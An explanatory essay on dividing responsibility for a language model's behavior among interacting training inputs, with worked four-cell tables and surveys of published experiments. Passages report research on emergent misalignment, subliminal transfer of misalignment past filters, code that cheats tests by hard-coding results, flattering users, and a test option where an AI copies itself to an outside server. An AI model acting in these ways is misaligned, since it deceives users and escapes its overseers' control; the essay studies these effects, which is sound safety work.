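# Apportioning responsibility for a model's behavior among jointly necessary training inputs

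## What does it mean for training inputs to be jointly necessary?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous corpus of web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to certain standards, such as declining to help with a crime. A training input is anything developers supply or select in either phase that shapes the model, such as the corpus, a written statement of how the model should behave, a batch of practice questions or a rule for discarding bad examples.

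When a model behaves well or badly, its developers usually want to know which input to keep or fix. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask which stage of development is responsible for a behavior, and to what extent. Asking about extent assumes that responsibility can be divided into amounts and shared among the stages. This is easy enough if each input contributes separately to the behavior. It is much less clear how to do it if the inputs are jointly necessary, meaning that the behavior disappears when a developer removes any one of them. Similarly, if a safe-deposit box opens only when two people turn two keys, it would be odd to ask what percentage of the opening was due to the left key.

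### A post-training pipeline, step by step

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe a current pipeline in enough detail to see who supplied what. Their aim was to train a model to follow a short "constitution", a document of principles. (Principles here are written statements of how a model should behave, which developers use to generate, judge or revise training data.)

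They started from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already pretrained and taught to reason before answering. People at OpenAI chose the pretraining corpus, and a great many other people wrote it without knowing it would be used for training. Pretraining leaves a model with a pretraining prior, the tendencies it has before any later training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, hypothesizes that a model falls back on this prior wherever safety training leaves a gap.

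Next, Khursheed and colleagues supplied five principles: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. They included the last two because those preferences are easy to measure in a model that did not already have them. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each version of the constitution into about 13,000 to 14,000 synthetic documents describing a model that follows the rules, and trained gpt-oss-20b on those documents.

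The principles do not always come from humans alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic says that it asked earlier versions of Claude for input on the text. The public can also be involved. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss model's developers put the eleven articles of their charter to survey respondents, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow them.

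Seed prompts are the starting prompts from which a model generates synthetic training data. In this pipeline, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them as questions to which one of the five rules applies. Humans gave it a page of instructions to make the questions sound like a real user's, make them self-contained, and avoid role-play and hypotheticals. Other developers divide the work differently. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote several prompts by hand for each assertion in their constitutions and had a model expand the list. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues instead gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behavior that worried them, and Claude derived the relevant principles, the types of prompt, the scenarios and the prompts. Claude also rewrote the prompts, with human guidance on details such as how rarely real users introduce themselves by name.

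Then gpt-oss-20b answered the questions with the constitution in its developer message, a block of instructions placed before the user's question. The researchers deleted those instructions from the examples before training so that the model would learn to give such answers without them. The model that writes the answers can differ from the one that learns from them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a version in which a stronger "teacher" model writes the reasoning and the answer for a weaker student, so the student's behavior also depends on the teacher's whole training history.

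Khursheed and colleagues then applied a filter, a rule or model that decides which examples stay in the training data. They kept only answers that were consistent with the constitution in both the reasoning and the final text. They trained on 2,052 of these pairs, mixed with about 3,000 mathematics and coding problems.

The last input was a reward model, which scores responses so that further training can raise the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled this role, checking each new answer against the constitution through 60 steps of reinforcement learning. For Apertus, another model rated responses from 1 to 9 with the full charter in its prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method in which a single model with access to the company's safety policies first filters the examples and later supplies the reward.

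To produce the final model, people chose the starting model, supplied the rules, wrote the instructions for every generating and judging model, and set the quantities. Models wrote the documents, questions and answers, and assigned the scores. The constitution entered the process through the documents, the developer message, the filter and the reward. Nearly all the human contributions affected the final model through something that another model wrote or decided.

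### The value function and its four cells

To describe such a pipeline exactly, we need a number for the behavior, such as the share of test responses that show it. We call this number the behavior measure. For any set S of the inputs, v(S) is the behavior measure of a model trained with only those inputs, and v is called the value function. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for groups of training data. The definition extends to principles, filters and reward models once we specify what leaving each one out means. For example, leaving out a principle could mean removing it or replacing it with a different one.

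The notation v(S) can be misleading because it has another use. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains that it can also stand for a finished model's prediction when part of the model's input is hidden, which involves no retraining. Studying training inputs requires the version with retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Six inputs require 2⁶ = 64 training runs, one for each subset.

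The removal effect of an input is the behavior measure with all inputs present minus the measure with only that input removed. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a training stage the same way, as observed behavior minus the behavior of a counterfactual model that skipped the stage's updates.

With two inputs, A and B, there are only four sets to consider, and the value function fits in four cells. Inputs are additive if A changes the measure by the same amount whether or not B is present. Any departure from that is an interaction:

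interaction = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

The interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the formula gives no basis for assigning the interaction to either input. Most of the difficulty in dividing responsibility into shares comes from this symmetry.

The table below gives four invented cases. The first four rows are percentages of test responses that show the behavior, and the other rows follow from them by subtraction.

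| | Additive | Jointly necessary | Overdetermined | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 30 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| B only | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Gain from neither to both | 50 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Removal effect of A | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Removal effect of B | 30 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Interaction | 0 | +60 | −60 | −60 |

In the additive case, the removal effects are 20 for A and 30 for B, which add up to the whole gain of 50. We can therefore assign two fifths of the gain to A and three fifths to B.

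Suppose A, a principle against taking bribes, and B, a set of seed prompts in which someone offers a bribe, are jointly necessary. Without the prompts, no training example involves bribery, and without the principle, the answers to those prompts are ordinary. Removing either input eliminates the full 60 points, so the removal effects add up to 120, twice the total to be explained. With five jointly necessary inputs, they would add up to 300. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same excess in medicine and law. If a worker who smoked and breathed asbestos gets lung cancer, both exposures may pass the "but-for" test (but for this, no disease), so shares based on necessity can sum to well over 100%.

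A behavior is overdetermined if it would remain after the removal of any single input, because the other inputs are enough to produce it. A filter and a reward model that both select for polite answers might produce this pattern. Both removal effects are then zero, so a developer who removed the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though removing both reduces the behavior from 60 to zero.

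Inputs can also work against each other. In the last column, A alone would produce the behavior in 80% of responses, and adding B reduces that to 20%, so B's removal effect is negative. The interaction is −60, exactly as in the overdetermined case. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the four-term formula to the information that a robot-control model receives, also warns that a negative value can indicate either redundancy or suppression. We can distinguish the two from the four cells, but not from the interaction alone. Inputs can oppose each other even without an interaction. If the cells were 30, 70, 10 and 50, A would add 40 points and B would subtract 20, whether or not the other was present.

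Real pipelines have more than two inputs, so a four-cell table for any two of them depends on which others are present. Suppose a behavior appears only when a principle, seed prompts and a filter are all present. If the principle and the prompts are tested without the filter, all four cells are zero and the table shows no interaction. *IMPACT-VLA* deals with this by averaging the formula over many combinations of the remaining inputs.

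The patterns also nest. Heidari and colleagues describe a case where a model answers a question correctly only if its training included at least one data group from each of several sets of interchangeable groups. Similarly, a behavior might need a pipeline's seed prompts plus either its filter or its reward model. Removing inputs one at a time would then give the seed prompts all the credit and the filter and reward model none, even though the behavior would disappear if both were removed.

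### Necessary or sufficient, and for what

An input is necessary if the behavior is absent without it, and sufficient if the behavior is present with it regardless of the other inputs. In the jointly necessary column, A and B are each necessary but are sufficient only together. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) describes lung cancers that require both smoking and asbestos as having "jointly necessary and sufficient causes". In the overdetermined column, each input is sufficient and neither is necessary.

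Calling a training input "necessary" or "sufficient" assumes a fixed background. No principle is sufficient for any behavior without a pretrained model to train on it. The pretrained model is necessary for every behavior of the final model, good or bad, which suggests that necessity alone is a poor guide to what deserves attention.

Percentages can also hide how many prompts need both inputs. Luo and colleagues sort patients by what would have happened to them under every combination of exposures. Some would get cancer only with both exposures, some with either, some only with one in particular, and some regardless. Test prompts can be sorted the same way. In the additive column, 100 prompts could include 10 that bring out the behavior regardless, 20 that need A and 30 that need B. They could instead include 10 that bring it out regardless, 10 that need B, 20 that need either one and 20 that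 need both together. Both mixtures give 10% with neither input, 30% with A alone, 40% with B alone and 60% with both. In the second mixture, the interaction is zero only because the 20 prompts that need both inputs cancel the 20 for which either is enough. So inputs can be additive on average and still be jointly necessary for particular responses.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about one model or about how models differ. Suppose ten models were all trained on the bribery principle, but only five were also trained on the bribery prompts, and only those five refuse bribes. The prompts account for the entire difference between the two groups, because the principle doesn't vary. Yet in each of the five models that refuse, the principle is as necessary as the prompts. If the developers had instead given all ten models the prompts and only five the principle, the principle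 would have accounted for the entire difference, even though training worked the same way.

Chance complicates the case of a single model, because two training runs with identical inputs can produce different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a run. Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing behavior to data analyze an "average model", the one expected from a given dataset, whereas people who ask about credit or blame are usually asking about a particular released model.

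Even a developer who knew the value function for every combination of inputs would face two further questions. The first is whether each input has a share of the gain at all when effects don't add, as when the removal effects total 120 points or zero out of a gain of 60. Some formulas always produce a share, such as the Shapley value, which averages an input's marginal contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, but that share may be only a convention. The second is which human input caused the behavior. Someone who asks this expects the answer to be a particular decision, such as the wording of a rule, the instructions for the prompts, or the choice of filter. If the behavior needed all of these, and each worked through text that a model wrote, it is unclear whether the question has an answer.

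## How have experiments shown that training inputs interact?

A four-cell comparison works even when an input can't be removed. Nobody can train a chatbot without a pretrained model, so researchers swap one pretrained model for another and compare how the same change in the data affects each.

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on pretrained models, preference data, training prompts, teacher models and reinforcement learning. Most don't compute the interaction, but several report the numbers needed to do so.

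### The same preference data on different pretrained models

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model's scores depend on which language model the developers started from, so the preference data doesn't fully determine them.

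The researchers began with ten public reward models that rank highly on the RewardBench benchmark, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half for the worst, and looked at how each reward model ranked possible one-word answers. The words came from a psychological dictionary that sorts them into "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, as in "love" and "friends").

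Llama-based models ranked agency words higher for the greatest thing than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium effect. The contrast is easier to see in each model's ten best-scoring answers, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

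This comparison can't isolate the pretrained model's effect, because the ten reward models were not all trained on the same preference data and they also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was widest early in training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and never closed. They then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The choice of dataset had little effect, but the quantity of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma.

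The narrowing is an interaction between the pretrained model and the preference data, because the same data moved the two reward models in opposite directions. If the effects were additive, the data would have moved both models by the same amount and the gap between them would have stayed constant. During training, the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" in its ranking and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". Whether this preference data favors agency or communion therefore depends on the pretrained model.

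More data did not always close the gap. In an exploratory test with Qwen, a Chinese model family with an even stronger preference for communion, the gap to the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be because that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model. If they are right, the interaction between pretrained model and preference data also depends on the training method. The controlled results come from small models and one-word answers, with one trained model for each condition, so I trust the direction of the effect more than the figure of 100,000.

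The researchers found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any instruction or preference training. A pretraining corpus can therefore affect the final model in two ways, through the model that developers are training and through the reward model that scores its outputs.

### The same reinforcement learning on different pretraining mixtures

Replacing Llama with Gemma changes the corpus, the architecture and much else at once. To vary only the corpus, researchers have to pretrain the models themselves, which most can afford to do only at a small scale.

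Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included up to three collections of worked problems, each in a recognizable style. TinyGSM solves problems with short computer programs, OpenMathInstruct1 uses programs in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary sentences. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with grade-school math questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of style. The models still consistently converged on one style and largely dropped the others.

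Which answer style became dominant after reinforcement learning depended on the pretraining mixture. One small model was pretrained on one pass over TinyGSM and four over OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but it switched to mostly TinyGSM-style answers within one pass over the questions. Another model, pretrained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1, started from a similar split, but the same reinforcement learning left it with almost entirely OpenMathInstruct1-style answers and lower accuracy. The mix of styles before reinforcement learning was therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

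The outcome also depended on model size. After pretraining on all three collections, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM's programs, while the 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary sentences, even though it had used them least often at the start. A stronger penalty for drifting from the pretrained model preserved some answers in a less favored style. The claim that reinforcement learning caused the model to answer in code would therefore be true of some of these runs and false of others.

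Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found something closer to joint necessity. They generated arithmetic word problems with the same underlying structure but different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two operations in another, and varied how common the second setting was. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting.

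When the rarer setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer to it. At 1%, the models improved even on its 20-operation problems. Gains reached 60% on a measure that gave a model credit if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right steps and the right answer. The two-operation examples could hardly have taught 20-operation reasoning in that setting alone, and without them the reinforcement learning had too little to build on. The jump between 0.1% and 1% also shows that an input's effect can depend on how much of another input is present, not just on whether it is present.

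Pretraining can also change how far the effects of later training spread. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial version of this with a model the size of GPT-2 small. Each task in their artificial language has two valid answers, and they labeled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained four models, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the data, and then trained all four to give the aligned answers. They then gave each model eight steps of training on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, which stands in for a topic.

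They measured how often the model gave misaligned answers outside the combination of task and domain it was trained on, and divided this by the rate within that combination, because a model that misbehaves more where it was trained would be expected to misbehave more elsewhere too. For a hard task, the ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, it stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31.

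I read this result cautiously. The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are arbitrary, so nothing in the experiment resembles harm. The ratio also seems to use the rate after the narrow training rather than the increase over the rate before it. If so, some of the difference could predate that training. Askin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern holds for natural language.

### The same examples under different training prompts

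Developers can also keep the training examples the same and change only the prompt that comes with them. Two teams published versions of this idea in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, paired math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples, it learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals, even on unrelated prompts. They then trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each one. Tested without the instruction, this second model answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead trained with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." and again tested without it, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

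Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gave the examples a low probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers likely, training on them corrects little and puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

One of their follow-up experiments supports this and adds a third input. They trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on the capitalized Spanish examples with "You are Bob." as the instruction, and this worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. Without the earlier training, the sentence did not have this effect. A matching experiment, in which "You are Alice." stood for capital letters, worked less well. So the prompt's effect on what the model learned from the examples depended on its earlier training.

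The method also works on more worrying data. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training data greatly reduced this misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A placebo instruction about writing code, with no mention of errors, did not help. Removing the malicious instruction therefore makes the model more misaligned, even though it would be the obvious suspect for a developer searching the dataset for the cause of bad behavior.

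Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea in four settings: code that cheats on tests, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, flattery of users who propose answers to math problems, and toxic replies on Reddit. In the coding setting, all the training solutions cheated by hard-coding the expected result. Instructing the model during training to write code that passes only the given test led to less cheating and more correct solutions afterwards. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the programming language C#, did much worse, which rules out the possibility that any mismatch between training and test prompts would have had the same effect.

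Wichers and colleagues completed the comparison by adding the same kinds of instruction to data without the bad behavior. Performance did not drop significantly in any setting, although the model trained on the Reddit data became worse at following instructions. So the instruction has a large effect when the examples are flawed and a fairly small one when they aren't, which is an interaction by the four-cell formula. In most cases the researchers averaged at least five training runs with different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

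However, the exact wording of the training prompt can matter a great deal. In the flattery setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. A measured effect of "the training prompt" is therefore the effect of one particular sentence. Both teams also tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, and not reinforcement learning.

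*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction score much better on the standard test, but still give misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). The training prompt may have confined the misalignment to certain contexts. If so, the size of the interaction depends on which contexts the testers try.

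### Teachers, texts and starting models

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. In its best-known example, as Askin and colleagues recount it, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass through numbers, code or written reasoning in the same way, even after researchers filter the data to remove signs of it.

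The teacher and student in the original experiments had the same starting model, which helps to explain how training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls. The teacher differs from the starting model by a small change to its parameters, which slightly alters everything it writes, including numbers. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters move in a similar direction, and it also acquires the preference for owls. A student with different starting parameters may learn to imitate the same numbers through quite different changes.

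The preference for owls can't be attributed to the numbers or the starting model alone. The numbers contain no reference to owls, and they produce the preference only when a particular starting model trains on them. That model has no special preference for owls before it trains on the numbers.

Draganov and colleagues later reported, in 2025, that subliminal learning can happen even when the teacher and student start from different models. A shared starting model may therefore make the transfer much easier without being necessary. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student model always starts from the same model as its teacher, so they don't test whether a shared starting model is necessary.

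Askin and colleagues separated two inputs that ordinary subliminal learning combines, the teacher and the text. Normally, the teacher writes the text and the student imitates it, so changing the teacher also changes the text. They instead used distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The text can then come from anyone.

They made teachers misaligned by training each on harmful answers to one kind of request in one domain, such as tutoring in medicine or summarizing in sports. They then paired each of two teachers with texts written by each of two models, keeping the prompts the same. For students based on Qwen3-14B, the table gives the percentage of answers to medical tutoring questions that were misaligned.

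| Teacher misaligned on | Text from the medical tutoring model | Text from the sports summarization model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 61.5 |
| Sports summarization | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Changing the teacher made a difference of 60.2 points with one text and 53.0 with the other. Changing the text made a difference of less than 4 points with either teacher. The measured interaction is 7.2 points, but each percentage comes from about 400 test questions, which gives the interaction a standard error of nearly 4 points even before allowing for differences between training runs. The true interaction may therefore be small or zero.

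The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. Students of the medical tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers to about 75% of requests for medical advice and about 26% of requests for sports summaries, whichever model had written the text. For students of the sports summarization teacher, the rates were about 21% and 22%.

With other pairs, the text mattered more. In a test with Llama models, one teacher was misaligned on critiques of financial writing and the other on medical advice. Students of the finance teacher gave misaligned financial critiques 65.5% of the time with text from the finance model and 54.2% with text from the medical model. For students of the medical teacher, the text made almost no difference (42.0% and 42.2%). The effect of the text therefore differed by 11.5 percentage points between the two teachers' students, an interaction with a standard error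 of about 5.

The data made the biggest difference when the researchers changed the prompts as well. Llama students trained on misaligned teachers' responses to everyday requests for advice, explanations, critiques and summaries reached a misalignment rate of 71.5%, up from 6.7% for the starting model. Those trained on responses to competition math problems reached only 31.8%, despite training on more than six times as many responses. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a "gate" that controls how much of the teacher's misalignment gets through, while the teacher determines which kinds of request the misalignment affects most.

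A student whose teacher is identical to itself already matches the teacher's probabilities, so distillation should leave it at 6.7% on any data. Replacing that aligned teacher with a misaligned one adds about 65 percentage points with everyday requests and about 25 with math problems, so the interaction between teacher and data is about 40 points. An interaction this large makes it hard to say how many of the 65 points are due to the teacher and how many to the requests.

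An aligned teacher can reverse the effect of harmful text. The researchers took Llama students that gave misaligned answers 75.3% of the time after imitating harmful examples, and trained them again on 800 of those examples. This time the students learned to match an aligned teacher's word probabilities on the text, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 3.3%.

Askin and colleagues also tested a filter in another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Before each training step, another model removed the student's misaligned answers, discarding 15–20% of the text. The Llama students' misalignment rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the filter also made little difference for the Qwen and OLMo students. This makes sense if the misalignment comes through the teacher's scores.

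### Which pairs of inputs still need a four-cell test?

These experiments varied different inputs, but in all of them the effect of one input depended on another. The second input sometimes changed the size of the effect, as with the math problems, and sometimes its direction, as with reinforcement learning and the TinyGSM style. Removing an input can therefore have opposite effects in two pipelines that differ in only one other respect.

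Most of the experiments vary either the starting model or the model that supplies the training signal. None varies a written principle and a filter independently, which matters for pipelines that train a model on a constitution. In the pipeline of Khursheed and colleagues, for example, the constitution guided both how answers were written and which ones the filter kept, so removing it would change both.

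In a four-cell test of a principle and a filter, the cell with only the filter is the difficult one to define. If the filter still checks answers against the principle, the principle hasn't been fully removed. A model without the principle in its prompt might produce a few suitable answers by chance, and the filter would select them, so the behavior could survive. If the filter checks only for general quality, the behavior might disappear. The measured interaction could differ between these two versions, so an experimenter would have to specify which one "without the principle" means.

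The filter experiment of Askin and colleagues is the closest of these to such a test, but it compares results with and without a filter only for misaligned teachers, and it involves no written principle. Inoculation prompting crosses a written instruction with a set of examples, which is a little like crossing a principle with seed prompts. But the instruction describes what the model should not learn, and the examples stay the same with or without it. In a constitution pipeline, the principle would also change the model's answers to the seed prompts.

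These experiments also don't cross a filter with a reward model, a pair that could overdetermine a behavior when both apply the same principle.

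## Does an interaction depend on how the behavior is measured?

The four-cell formula subtracts one percentage from another, but a developer could instead measure the factor by which an input multiplies the rate of a behavior, or how far it shifts the odds. Two inputs may interact strongly on one of these scales and not at all on another, even though the trained models and their responses are the same.

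### How a reward changes a model's probabilities

The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning with a reward model. If training pursued the reward alone, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. Training then tries to maximize

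average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The penalty's weight is 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues use in their study of reward models:

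new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is a possible response to a given prompt and r(y) is its reward. The term exp(β × r(y)) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power β × r(y), so a higher reward means a larger multiplier. Z is the sum of base probability times multiplier over all possible responses, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any candidate model, the quantity to be maximized equals a constant minus 1/β times the candidate's KL divergence from the distribution in the formula. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions match, so the best candidate is that distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the base model as the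 prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Now suppose that only two responses are possible: the model either invents a citation or admits that it has none. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for the other cancels Z:

new odds of inventing = base odds of inventing × exp(β × (r(invent) − r(admit)))

The odds of a response are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new log-odds are the base log-odds plus β times the difference in reward.

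In a hypothetical example, a model invents a citation with probability 0.0001 after pretraining on one corpus and 0.01 after pretraining on another. There are also two reward models. The neutral one scores responses equally with or without an invented citation, and the flawed one favors citations enough to multiply the odds of inventing one by 50.

| Corpus | Reward model | Probability of inventing | Log-odds |
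|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neutral | 0.01% | −9.21 |
| First | Flawed | 0.5% | −5.30 |
| Second | Neutral | 1% | −4.60 |
| Second | Flawed | 33.6% | −0.68 |

In log-odds, the flawed reward model adds 3.91 with either corpus and the second corpus adds 4.62 with either reward model, so the interaction is zero. In probability, the flawed reward model adds half a percentage point with the first corpus and 32.6 points with the second, an interaction of about 32 points. Undoing either change would remove nearly the whole increase in probability, so the two changes look almost jointly necessary. In log-probability, the interaction is slightly negative, because the flawed reward model multiplies the probability by about 50 with the first corpus and by only 34 with the second.

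The example extends to real models, which choose among countless responses. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that if every response in a class earns the same reward, ideal training leaves the proportions within the class as they were in the base model. A class such as "all answers with an invented citation" can then be treated as one response. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) divides responses into good and bad and shows that the slope of the penalty equals the change in log-odds from the base model, so log-odds are the unit in which this kind of training penalizes changes to a model.

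Real training only approximates the formula, because a model learns from the responses it samples. If it invents a citation once in 10,000 attempts, a short training run may never reward one. The flawed reward model would then have a smaller effect with the first corpus than the table shows, and the effects would no longer add in log-odds. At the extreme, if a response has a base probability of zero, no reward can raise it.

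Even in the ideal formula, not all inputs add in log-odds. The reward difference and β multiply each other, so changing the reward has more effect when the penalty is weak.

### Filtering a corpus and adding to it

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes a four-cell table of real results for two changes to a pretraining corpus. The researchers tested whether a model behaves worse because its corpus is full of stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), varying only the corpus's content about AI.

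The first change was a filter that discarded documents with terms such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", and documents that mentioned an AI or robot along with words such as "kills" or "deceives". The researchers replaced the flagged documents, 9.3% of the main pretraining data, with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same. The second change added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well.

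They measured behavior as the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action from two options, such as copying itself to an outside server instead of reporting the security flaw that made this possible. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 more from a textbook. The added documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table gives the rates before any post-training and the effects of filtering calculated from them.

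| | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtering only | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Added documents only | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Both | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Points removed by filtering, without added documents | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| Points removed by filtering, with added documents | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Proportional cut from filtering, without added documents | 31% | 45% |
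| Proportional cut from filtering, with added documents | 54% | 32% |

On the article questions, filtering removes fewer percentage points of misalignment when the documents are added, but a larger proportion of what remains. The smaller drop in percentage points was almost unavoidable, because filtering removed 13.8 points without the documents, and only 9.2 points remained once they were added. For the two effects to add in percentage points, the model with both changes would have needed a misalignment rate of −4.6%.

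The second result is much less firm. The published error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting each question (four formats, each with the answers in both orders). They don't cover chance differences between training runs, because the researchers could afford only one run per condition, at roughly $35,000 each. Even counting only the variation the error bars cover, the 54% cut would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. On the textbook questions the comparison goes the other way, and filtering achieves a smaller proportional cut when the added documents are present.

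Proportional changes also depend on which answer is counted. Filtering cuts misaligned answers to the article questions by 31% without the added documents and 54% with them, but it raises aligned answers by 25% and 6%, respectively. Log-odds avoid this problem because exchanging the two answers only changes the sign. Filtering lowers the log-odds of a misaligned answer to the article questions by 0.59 without the documents and 0.84 with them. The difference of 0.25 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.29, so these results are compatible with no interaction. On the textbook questions, filtering lowers the log-odds more without the documents (0.86) than with them (0.41).

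### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the measure makes the effects additive. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100-kilometer drive, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The psychologist Geoff Loftus had warned his field about such cases in 1978, apparently with little success. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in two-by-two designs in a leading journal's 2008 volume, and classified only four as nonremovable.

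A reversal, in which an input raises the measure in one condition and lowers it in another, is never removable. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from a large British study, where one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women.

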